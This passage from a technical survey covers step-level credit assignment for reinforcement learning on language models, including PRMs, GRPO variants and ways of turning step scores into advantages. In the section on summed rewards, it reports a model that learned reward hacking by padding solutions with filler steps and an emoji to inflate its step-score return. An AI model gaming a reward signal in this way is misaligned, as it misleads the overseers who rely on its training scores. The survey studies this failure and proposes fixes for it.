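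The changes averaged about zero, so they have little effect on a method that averages over many steps. VinePPO's continuations are already random draws, and replay noise acts much like redrawing some of them. The noise matters more when a method singles out individual tokens as critical. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the re-fed and stored-state runs shared 68% of their combined selections, compared with 84% for two stored-state runs. All the differences disappeared with inference code whose arithmetic does not depend on how requests are batched.

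Comparing continuations is harder for agents. Zhang points out that neither re-feeding text nor resuming the model's stored state restores an external environment, so a file the agent has deleted would still be missing.

### Longer segments and shared trees

Evaluating fewer prefixes reduces the number of continuations needed. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces SPO, which gives credit to segments of an answer. With nine continuations per prefix, an answer split into five segments needs 45 continuations, compared with 270 for 30 steps. SPO's chain version places segment boundaries by counting cutpoints, tokens to which the model gave a low probability and where the answer could easily have gone another way. In a comparison of splitting rules, this version had the smallest sampling budget and the best test accuracy, ahead of splitting at line breaks as VinePPO does. Estimating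 credit for every token improved accuracy only marginally over segments.

SPO's tree version also shares text between answers. In its 6-6-6 tree, the model writes six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and then continues each of those in six ways. This produces 216 finished answers from 258 segments. If all segments have equal length, that is as much text as 86 separate answers. A segment's value is the average outcome of the answers that contain it, so the same samples can be used both to train the model and to estimate segment values.

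Sharing segments makes the value estimates less precise. Each opening segment's value is estimated from 36 finished answers, but those answers share only six middle segments. If the middle segment largely decides the outcome, 36 answers give little more information than six independent ones would. At a success rate of one half, the standard error then lies between 0.08, for 36 independent answers, and 0.20, for six. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) explicitly treats tree design as the problem of choosing which prefix should get the next branch within a given compute budget. Its analysis accounts for how often the policy reaches a prefix and how much outcomes vary after each action.

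TEMPO, which Tran, Yao and Yu (2025) describe in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, needs no extra samples at all. It takes the group of answers that GRPO samples anyway and merges their identical openings into a tree. The value $V(s_t)$ of a prefix is the average reward of the answers that begin with it. The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{std}(R)}\Big[R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\Big]$$

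Where only one answer continues, or all continue with the same token, the value does not change and the formula reduces to GRPO. Where answers diverge, the formula also adds to each branch the change in average reward from taking that branch.

Tran and colleagues trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with six answers per question. On competition mathematics, TEMPO reached 87.0% with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger, compared with 82.4% and 87.6% for GRPO. On medical exam questions, it gained about three points at both sizes. These gains are surprisingly large because TEMPO changes the update so little. Its corrections along an answer telescope to $R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$, so in total they add only as much weight as GRPO already puts on a single token. In a separate test of group sizes from three to nine on the smaller model, the gain in mathematics was only about 0.5 to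 2 points.

### The step credit already inside GRPO

GRPO itself treats shared openings much as TEMPO does. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove this in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. Let $\lambda$ be a set of answers that share an opening. The model was in the same state at each shared token, so the gradient for that token is the same in every answer, and the answers' advantages simply add up:

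$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} \hat A_i = |\lambda| \cdot \frac{\mathrm{mean}_\lambda(R) - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $\mathrm{mean}_\lambda(R)$ is the average reward within the set and $|\lambda|$ is the number of answers in it. GRPO therefore has the same effect as a method that scores each shared opening by the success rate of its sampled continuations.

Suppose one of four answers to the ticket problem is correct, and that answer and one wrong answer both begin with "4 × 12 = 48". The advantages on that step are +1.73 and −0.58, which add up to +1.15, so GRPO reinforces the step even though one of the two answers is wrong. The formula gives the same total because half the answers with this opening are correct, compared with a quarter of the whole group.

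The proof assumes a single update per batch, so that clipping has no effect, and a loss averaged over all tokens in the group. If GRPO first divides each answer's loss by its length, shorter answers count for more in the sum. The result also implies that TEMPO's tree adds no information about outcomes to what GRPO's update already contains. TEMPO's correction only gives that information more weight where answers diverge. Once an answer has diverged from all the others, GRPO gives every remaining token the same credit.

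The amount of step credit in GRPO therefore depends on how much text the answers share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of six answers and found a shared opening in all but 12 of 6,700 groups. This is not strong evidence of extensive sharing, because a shared opening can be a single token. Reasoning models often start with the same stock phrase, so nearly every group will have one.

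If two answers that have agreed so far pick the same next token 99% of the time, they will share about 100 tokens on average. In a group of six, an answer's longest overlap with any of the other five will average about 230 tokens, which is less than 6% of a 4,000-token answer. The rest gets uniform credit. Even when two answers make the same argument in different words, their overlap ends at the first token that differs.

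Overlap increases with training. Sullivan and Koller found that the share of tokens inside shared openings rose steeply as accuracy levelled off. However, nearly identical answers tend to be right or wrong together, and the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Tran and colleagues sorted questions by how much their seven sampled answers branched. On questions whose answers diverged almost immediately, TEMPO behaved like GRPO and accuracy rose most slowly. This compares different questions, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

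### λ-GRPO

Sullivan and Koller regard the factor $|\lambda|$ as a flaw. In their example, six answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The average reward for that opening is 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely, even though the group's best answer starts with it. The factor makes this penalty three times as strong as it would be for an opening that occurs once. When a common opening is better than average, the same factor multiplies its reinforcement and makes the model less likely to try others.

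Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term in the loss by the number of answers that share the step:

$$\ell^{\lambda}_{i,t} = \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{|\lambda^{(i,t)}|}$$

Every distinct step then counts once at each position, however many answers contain it.

It is debatable whether the factor is a flaw. A policy gradient is supposed to weight each choice by how often the policy makes it, and $|\lambda|$ reflects that frequency. Under the current policy, the opening in the example does lead to below-average results. λ-GRPO gives rare steps more weight than the gradient of expected reward would, which encourages exploration. It also solves only part of the problem, because the shared opening still gets a negative advantage, though that advantage is no longer counted three times.

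Sullivan and Koller first tested λ-GRPO on a toy task designed to show the problem. A small language model chose left or right four times. One path earned the full reward, other paths with the same opening earned a negative reward, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. Across six versions of the task, λ-GRPO produced the best path 36–75% of the time near the end of training, compared with 0–40% for GRPO.

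They then trained two models on mathematics, with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, none | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion, none | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
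| Llama, 1 billion, 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The largest gain, 7.4 points, is over a GRPO run that left the model worse than before training, so nearly half of the gain only makes up for that decline. The other differences are 3.5, 1.6 and −0.2 points. Some of the benchmarks are very small, and on one with 30 problems the standard error for the Qwen model is about 9 points. λ-GRPO also reached a higher peak on validation problems in less than half as many steps, and it added only about ten seconds of computation per run. The evidence supports trying λ-GRPO on small models, but it does not establish that weighting by frequency limited GRPO's performance.

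### GiGPO and recurring states in agents

Agents rarely write the same text twice, but they often return to the same place, such as a page of search results or a room. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses this repetition to compare actions without restoring the environment. Its method, GiGPO, samples several trajectories for one task, finds observations that occur more than once, and groups the turns that start from each. In an online shop, for instance, the agent may click the first item on a results page in one trajectory, the second item in another, and "next page" in a third. Comparing what follows each click shows which choice was better.

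For each turn, GiGPO adds up the rewards from there on, discounted by $\gamma$:

$$g_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

It then compares this return with the others in the same group and adds the result to the usual advantage of the whole trajectory:

$$A^S_t = \frac{g_t - \mathrm{mean}(g)}{\mathrm{std}(g)}, \qquad A_t = A^E + \omega A^S_t$$

$A^E$ is the trajectory's advantage, as in GRPO, and *State2State* (2026) describes $\omega$ as the strength of the step-level credit. The discount makes earlier successes worth more. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a success four turns later is worth 0.81, and one ten turns later is worth 0.60.

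*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects the published results. In simulated household tasks, GiGPO raised success from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 77.6% to 90.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In an online shop, the gains were 10.6 and 9.1 points, respectively. These gains are larger than most in mathematics, as one would expect where states recur. The same paper reports results from training the smaller model with different mixtures of trajectory and step credit. In the household tasks, trajectory credit alone gave 85.9% success, step credit alone gave 84.6%, and equal weights gave 93.1%, suggesting that each signal corrects errors in the other.

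GiGPO's weakness is its dependence on matching states. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it needs a rule for deciding when two turns start from equivalent states. If the rule is strict, many groups contain only one turn, whose return equals the group mean, so it gets no step credit. Some implementations compare such a turn with all the others in the task, which brings back much of the original problem. Other methods reduce local credit when it is based on too few comparisons.

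A loose rule groups turns that are not comparable. Two agents may both see a closed fridge when only one of them already holds the egg it needs. If that agent succeeds, GiGPO credits its next action for progress made in earlier turns. HGPO, a later method, also groups turns by how much recent history they share. In one set of published comparisons on the household tasks, HGPO beat GiGPO by only 1.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.3 at 7 billion. The training set-up can matter more than the grouping rule. In the same comparisons, GiGPO scored 93.3% with the smaller model, 6.6 points more than in its original results, after changes to the software and the amount of history the agent saw.

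### OPPO's running estimate of success

It is also possible to estimate how the chance of success changes without sampling any continuations. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, do this by asking how much more likely each token becomes once the model knows the correct answer. Let $b_t$ be the probability of token $t$ in answers that will succeed, divided by its probability in answers that will fail. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds of success by $b_t$:

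$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1 - V_{t+1}} = b_t \cdot \frac{V_t}{1 - V_t}$$

The token's credit is $V_{t+1} - V_t$, as before, and the starting value comes from the group's success rate. If the chance of success is 50%, a token that is twice as likely in successful answers as in failed ones raises the odds from 1 to 2 and the chance to 67%, so its credit is +0.17. If the chance is already 95%, the same token's credit is only +0.02. Credit is therefore larger when the outcome is still uncertain.

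The true $b_t$ is unknown, so OPPO approximates it. For the successful case, it adds the reference answer to the prompt and scores the existing text again, which requires one extra pass through the model and no new sampling. For the failing case, it uses the token's ordinary probability without the reference answer, but that probability is a mixture of success and failure. In the 50% example, the measured ratio would be 1.33 instead of 2, and the credit would be +0.07 instead of +0.17. The error is largest where the outcome is most uncertain, which is also where OPPO assigns the most credit.

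On a 4-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues' method scored 76.0% on 500 competition problems and 49.5% on a harder exam, compared with 72.8% and 46.4% for GRPO. Without the running estimate of success, the exam score fell to 46.8%, so most of the gain on that exam came from tracking $V$. The method's lead over GRPO grew with answer length, from 0.7 points on answers of up to 256 tokens to 10.8 points on those above 1,024. Scoring the tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model improved results further, but this partly amounts to learning from a stronger model.

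The signs of OPPO's credits were unreliable because text that merely resembles the reference answer becomes more likely when the model can see that answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. When Li and colleagues trained on the signs as estimated, reward began to fall after about 150 updates and the exam score ended at 43.0%, below GRPO's. OPPO therefore keeps only the size of each credit and takes its sign from the outcome of the whole answer. This stabilises training, but OPPO can no longer reward good steps in a failed answer. In such an answer, the more a step raised the estimated chance of success, the more strongly OPPO penalises it.

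## Judging steps directly with reward models, critics and evidence checks

A step judge scores the step itself, without sampling continuations from the policy to measure the outcomes it leads to. The judge may be a trained process reward model (PRM), a prompted language model or a check of the step against a list of facts, and the scores from these judges do not all mean the same thing.

### PRMs trained on human labels

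PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was unclear, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. To get more from each label, the team chose solutions that its best PRM so far rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, so each had to contain an error the PRM had missed. In a simulation where a large PRM stood in for the labellers, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

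The PRM is a language model fine-tuned to predict each step's label after the step's last token. Given a question and a solution, it returns the probability that each step is correct, scoring the whole solution in a single pass. To compare solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give a solution score of about 0.60.

### PRMs trained on rollouts

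*Math-Shepherd* (2023) trains a PRM without human labellers. It labels each step with the success rate of sampled continuations, much the same estimate that VinePPO uses. But it computes the labels in advance and trains the PRM to predict them for new text. Step-by-step PPO with this PRM raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

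Step labels estimated from a model's continuations hold only for that model. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *ProcessBench* and add that a continuation can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In their study, experts checked solutions with correct final answers and found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. On hard problems, a high success rate among continuations from a step is therefore weak evidence that the step is sound.

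### PRIME and rewards from probability ratios

It is also possible to get token-level scores from outcome labels alone, without continuations. The method, called an implicit PRM, takes a language model $\pi_\phi$ and a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and defines the score of a whole answer as

$$R_\phi = \sum_t r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

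Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that $R_\phi$ is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Since $R_\phi$ is a sum over tokens, each term $r_t$ can then serve as the reward for its token.

The justification comes from a result about policies that maximise reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the reference. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in that problem, the log-ratio satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

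When there is no reward until the end, the right-hand side is a change in value, which is the form of the ideal step credit. But $V^*$ is the value under the optimal policy, not the policy being trained. The outcome labels also constrain only the sum of the token scores, so errors in individual scores can cancel out without being detected.

PRIME uses this score in policy-gradient training. According to Fei, Kong and colleagues (2025) in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Masked Step Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, PRIME updates the implicit PRM throughout training and combines its token rewards with the outcome reward to compute advantages. They object that PRIME normalises the rewards of all tokens as one group, although the tokens come from different states. The additional model also takes up memory and has to be trained.

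### SPRO and the policy's own probabilities

SPRO, the method that Fei and colleagues propose, drops the separate model and computes the log-ratio from the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. For answer $i$ it adds up the ratios as far as token $t$ and subtracts the average at the same position over the group's other answers and itself, leaving out any that have already ended:

$$\tilde R_{i,t} = \sum_{j \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,j} \mid s_{i,j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{i,j} \mid s_{i,j})}, \qquad \mathrm{MSA}_{i,t} = \tilde R_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}_{\,i' \text{ reaching } t}\big(\tilde R_{i',t}\big)$$

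This is the masked step advantage, which SPRO adds to the usual GRPO advantage. A "step" here is a token position, not a unit of reasoning. If two answers reach token 50 with totals of +0.3 and −0.1, their masked step advantages there are +0.2 and −0.2. If only one answer reaches token 50, its masked step advantage there is zero, so an answer gets no extra advantage just for being longer than the others.

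The theoretical argument for SPRO is weaker than the one for PRIME. Fei and colleagues start from the fact that any language model is optimal for *some* token-level reward, and infer that a better model assigns credit more accurately. But a partly trained policy may be optimal for a different reward from the one that training is meant to maximise. PRIME fits its ratio to outcomes, whereas SPRO's ratio only measures how far training has already moved the policy.

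In the extra term, the total accumulated before token $t$ acts as a baseline and cancels on average, leaving the token's own log-ratio. Weighting the update by this log-ratio increases the policy's divergence from the reference at that position. Setting aside clipping and length division, the masked step advantage therefore rewards divergence, whereas GRPO's $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term penalizes it. This may help exploration, but it does not separately evaluate the reasoning.

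Even so, SPRO performed well. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 38.4% across four mathematics and two programming benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for PRIME and 33.5% for GRPO. Its answers were about a third shorter than GRPO's.

### Generative judges

A generative judge writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. Any capable language model can do this with a suitable prompt, and further training can improve it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that generative judges typically outperform PRMs that output only a number when both start from the same base model, but usually take longer to run.

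Some generative judges go through the whole solution in one pass and list the wrong steps, which is the output that the training method CAPO uses. The verifier that Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trained reads a theorem and a numbered proof, reasons about it, and then labels every step and the proof as a whole. They trained it with GRPO on the reward

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{overall verdict correct}]$$

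For a proof with an error, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the share of correct steps labelled correct times the share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect. If the proof contains both kinds of step, a judge that gives every step the same label therefore gets a step reward of zero. A judge that labels one of two incorrect steps as correct and makes no other mistake gets 0.5 for the steps and 0.65 overall.

The labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model wrote each step twice, once in prose and once in Lean's language, and the result of Lean's check became the label for the prose version. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotation. The labels are noisy because a formal step can fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used another model to audit 30 steps from the most common class of mathematical error, and it classified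 13 of them as sound.

Other generative judges evaluate one step at a time. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the question, the earlier steps with its verdicts on them, the current step and all the later ones. The later steps help because a reasoning model often tries an idea, notices a problem and turns back. A judge that doesn't see the model turn back may mistake the abandoned idea for the first error. In one test, showing the judge the later steps reduced the share of cases where it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. In policy-gradient training, the answer is already complete, so providing the later steps requires no extra sampling.

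### Evidence checks

An evidence check compares each step with a set of required facts. Let $E$ be the facts that the question requires and $U_k$ the facts that step $k$ draws on. The test is whether

$$U_k \subseteq E$$

and the answer is yes or no. A step that passes is a supported step. FaithRL's verifier is of this type. A related idea appears in TICK, which Liu, Xu and colleagues describe: it turns an instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions, though it puts them to the whole response instead of to single steps.

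If the list $E$ leaves out a fact that an unusual but valid solution needs, the check rejects that solution's steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly warn that when a judge works from written criteria, a missing or irrelevant criterion can make the score misleading, even if the judge's explanation is fluent. An evidence check also doesn't catch arithmetic errors in steps that use the right facts.

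### Four meanings of a step score

The ticket problem, with four tickets at £12 and one shared £8 discount, shows how far these scores can differ. Suppose the question also mentions that the show lasts two hours. The required facts are the number of friends, the price and the shared discount. A model writes the four steps below and reaches the correct answer, £10. The chances of success are invented, and the evidence check accepts results from earlier steps as evidence.

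| Step | Correct, taken by itself | Chance of success afterwards | Position of first error | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 12 = 48. | Yes | 0.60 | Before it | Yes |
| 2. 48 − 8 = 42. | No | 0.20 | Here | Yes |
| 3. 42 ÷ 4 = 10.5. | Yes | 0.15 | After it | Yes |
| 4. The show lasts 2 hours, and the nearest multiple of 2 is 10, so each pays 10. | No | 1.00 | After it | No |

A judge of correctness rejects steps 2 and 4. A judge of eventual success scores step 4 highest because it reaches the right number, even though its reasoning is the worst in the answer. A judge that looks for the first error returns "step 2", with no verdict on the rest. The evidence check rejects only step 4 and misses the subtraction error in step 2.

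Models trained on PRM800K labels learn to score correctness, while those trained on Math-Shepherd's labels learn to predict success. Converting one kind of score into the other requires an additional rule. For example, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) counts a step as correct if a value-like score rises by more than a threshold across that step, and uses the threshold that works best on one part of the benchmark.

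### Why the first error has a clearer ground truth

Step 3 in the table correctly divides a wrong number, so whether it counts as "correct" depends on convention. Zheng and colleagues give the same reason for asking only about the earliest error. Up to that point, every premise is true, so one can judge a step by whether it follows from the previous steps. After it, two careful experts can understand a step the same way and still label it differently.

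Datasets that label every step need a rule for steps that follow a mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of proofs by leading models, counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong. LeanPRM marks every step after the first failure as incorrect, even if the step doesn't depend on the failure. The choice can have a large effect. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) used judges to pick the best of eight agent runs, and compared carrying errors forward to later steps with judging each step independently. Judging independently lowered one reasoning model's selection accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9%, but raised its non-reasoning counterpart's from 49.1% to 52.8%.

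Finding the first error in a solution is still hard for people. For ProcessBench, three doctoral-level mathematics experts examined each solution, and up to two more were added if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never got three matching verdicts, and the benchmark's ground truth is clearer partly because these most disputed cases are gone. Among the remaining erroneous solutions to the hardest problems, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8%.

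### How accurate the judges are

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems that range from grade school to olympiad level. A judge must name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. If $a_e$ is its accuracy on solutions with an error and $a_c$ its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

averaged over four sets of problems. A judge that approves everything has $a_e = 0$ and scores 0.

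Song, Su and colleagues (2025) labeled all 83,456 steps in *PRMBench*. To avoid the ambiguity about later steps, they took correct solutions from PRM800K and had a language model insert errors of known types, such as false statements, contradictions and missing conditions. Redundant and circular steps also count as errors, even if they contain nothing false. The benchmark's score is the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for wrong steps.

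| Judge | Year of result | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 2024–25 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 2024–25 | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| PURE-PRM-7B | 2025 | 57.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 2026 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Verifier trained on PRM800K, 4 billion parameters | 2026 | 83.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 2026 | 84.9 | – |
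| Human volunteers | 2025 | – | 83.8 |

In 2025, PURE-PRM-7B, a PRM with 7 billion parameters, averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench across the four results listed in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). By late 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had trained a smaller model that scored 83.0. It was trained on the same human labels from 2023 but could reason before answering. Much of the improvement came from the base model, which scored 74.3 before any training as a judge. That is close to GPRM's 75.8, although the two tests used different prompts.

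Among prompted models in the LeanPRM comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.9 on ProcessBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8. All three scores are below the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues measured in 2024 for o1-mini, a much older reasoning model. Judges are unlikely to have become worse. The newer test used different instructions, which required a label for every step, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own labels may be wrong. Above about 80, score differences probably reflect the prompt and the labels as much as the judge's ability.

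GPRM's score of 74.6 is among the best PRMBench results of 2026, but it is nine points below that of the human volunteers. Part of its lead may come from familiarity with the material, because Zhang and colleagues trained it partly on PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. On the narrower task of locating the first inserted error, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were right only 48.6% of the time.

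An average score can also hide which mistakes a judge makes. Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B, a PRM, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 30.1% of correct steps but caught 79.7% of wrong ones. In training, a judge like ReasonEval-7B would leave most wrong steps unpenalised, while one like Skywork-PRM-7B would penalise most correct steps.

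A good score on error detection also doesn't mean that a judge is good at choosing answers. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each pick the best of eight solutions. Math-Shepherd's PRM picked a correct answer 74.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did so 73.4% of the time, although they scored 47.0 and 65.5 respectively on PRMBench. A model trained to predict success can therefore be useful for choosing answers even if it is poor at identifying which step went wrong.

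Accuracy falls on harder material. On Hard2Verify, whose 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems contain subtler errors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 for finding the first error, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the same Hard2Verify task. Pandit and colleagues attribute such failures to weak judges approving nearly every step. Training data also matter. A 4-billion-parameter verifier judged whole Hard2Verify solutions with a balanced accuracy of 72.8% when trained on LeanPRM's proofs and 63.1% when trained on PRM800K, but the LeanPRM-trained version scored eight points lower on ProcessBench.

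GPRM found the earliest wrong step in 54.0% of failed agent runs without training on agent data, compared with 45.0% for a debugging system built on GPT-4.1. A judge with 54.0% accuracy would still assign blame to the wrong step in nearly half of failed runs.

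## Turning step scores into advantages by sum, minimum or difference

Policy-gradient training weights each token by an advantage, so a training method has to convert the judge's step scores into advantages. The same scores can train very different behaviour depending on the conversion rule. Suppose a judge gives the four steps of a wrong answer the scores 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1, where the negative score marks an error. The table shows each step's return (the total reward credited to it) under four rules, without the baseline or any reward for the final answer.

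| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of this score and all later ones | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Minimum score | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Clip: shortfall below 0.3, summed | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Delta: difference from the next score, summed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The sum is the standard rule in reinforcement learning. Here it reinforces three steps of a flawed answer and gives the first step four times as much credit as the third, although their scores are equal. The minimum discourages all four steps. Three of them may be sound, so rewarding them may be correct. The sum's main weakness is that a step's credit grows with the number of acceptable steps after it, which a model can increase by writing more steps.

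### How summed scores reward padding

This weakness can ruin a training run. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and each step also earned its score from a PRM. The model solved 24.9% of a set of competition problems before training and 30.6% after training with the final-answer reward alone. With the summed step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the data.

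The model had learned to write many tiny steps. One solution to a question about a number sequence opened with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and soon reached "Solve", which scored 0.93. It then continued with steps such as "Step ready" and a bare emoji, for a total return of 146.42. The PRM gave the later steps low scores, some near 0.12, but its scores were probabilities, which are never negative, so even a step rated almost certainly bad added a little reward.

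Gao and colleagues tested two obvious remedies by padding a correct solution and comparing its return with the original's. With a penalty for each step, solutions padded with nonsense or with a repeated middle step still got a higher return than the original. Averaging the scores over the steps did better in those cases, but under both remedies a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough got a higher return than the original. Averaging allows this because each repetition of a sentence that scores above the average raises the average.

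Standardising the PRM's scores, as in the original GRPO work, delayed the fall in accuracy but did not prevent it. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then proposed two rules that put a ceiling on the total return. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r^{\text{clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

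An ordinary good step gets zero reward and a bad one gets a negative reward, so filler cannot raise the return. Each nonsense step that scores below the threshold lowers the return further. But when every reward is zero or negative, the model also has an incentive to write fewer steps, since that is one way to avoid negative rewards.

The other rule, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution of $K$ steps,

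$$r^{\Delta}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_k & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

Summing these rewards from step $k$ onwards cancels every later score and leaves only $r_k$. The return at each step before the last is therefore that step's score plus the reward for the final answer. The total reward for the whole solution is the first step's score plus the reward for the final answer, however many times the solution repeats a step in between.

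Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order, so the total reward it adds to an answer depends on the first step's score. Delta can therefore change which answer is best, which shaping cannot do, but the effect is bounded.

Delta also leaves a smaller incentive to pad. The last step's return is only the reward for the final answer, while any earlier step's return also includes its own score. If the model can either finish now or first write one more harmless step that scores 0.9, the extra step has a return 0.9 higher than finishing. The total reward for the whole answer does not rise, because Delta subtracts the same 0.9 from the reward of the step before. But a policy gradient that weights each step by the rewards from that step onward does not count this subtraction against the extra step. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive, since a clipped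 score is never positive.

Combining Clip and Delta made a harmful training signal slightly useful. The combination also had the best accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token, at 31.4%, compared with 30.7% for Delta, 30.3% for Clip and 30.6% for training on final answers alone. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adding the combined rule changed accuracy on these problems by −0.4 to +0.9 points relative to final answers alone. With randomly sampled answers, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

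### PURE's minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from how people use PRMs to choose among finished answers. They usually rank each answer by its worst step, because one bad step can ruin a solution. The method PURE trains the model on the same quantity. If $w$ is the worst-scoring step of an $n$-step answer, the return of step $t$ is

$$g_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

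With the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led the model there. Later steps get nothing because they cannot change the minimum. The return also stays within the range of a single step's score, while a sum can grow with the number of steps. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points out that, in reinforcement learning in general, summing rewards in safety-critical tasks can let occasional high rewards hide a dangerous event.

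PURE does not compute the minimum directly. It multiplies each score by a softmax weight that is larger for lower scores,

$$r^*_i = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-r_j/T)} \, r_i$$

and then sums the results as usual, so existing training code needs no other change. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight falls on the worst step and the sum becomes the minimum. At $T = 0.1$, the value PURE uses, the four steps in the example have returns between −0.08 and −0.09. At $T = 1$ the returns are 0.17, 0.10, 0.03 and −0.03, which again reinforces the first three steps.

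Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures on a 7-billion-parameter model over 230 updates. Average accuracy was 42.8% at 0.01, 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at 1. The evidence for 0.1 is weak because that run's results on all five benchmarks match those of a supposedly different run in the main experiments, so one of the labels may be wrong.

An answer from one of the training runs shows how the rules differ. The model had to rotate one complex number around another, and it wrote three planning steps and then six calculation steps, several of them wrong. Summing gave the first planning step a return of 2.54 and the first wrong calculation a return of −1.07. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. The softmax version, at $T = 1$, gave all nine steps negative returns, the lowest being −0.32 at the first error.

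To get the advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$, PURE adds the reward for the final answer, $R_i$, and subtracts a separate baseline from each part:

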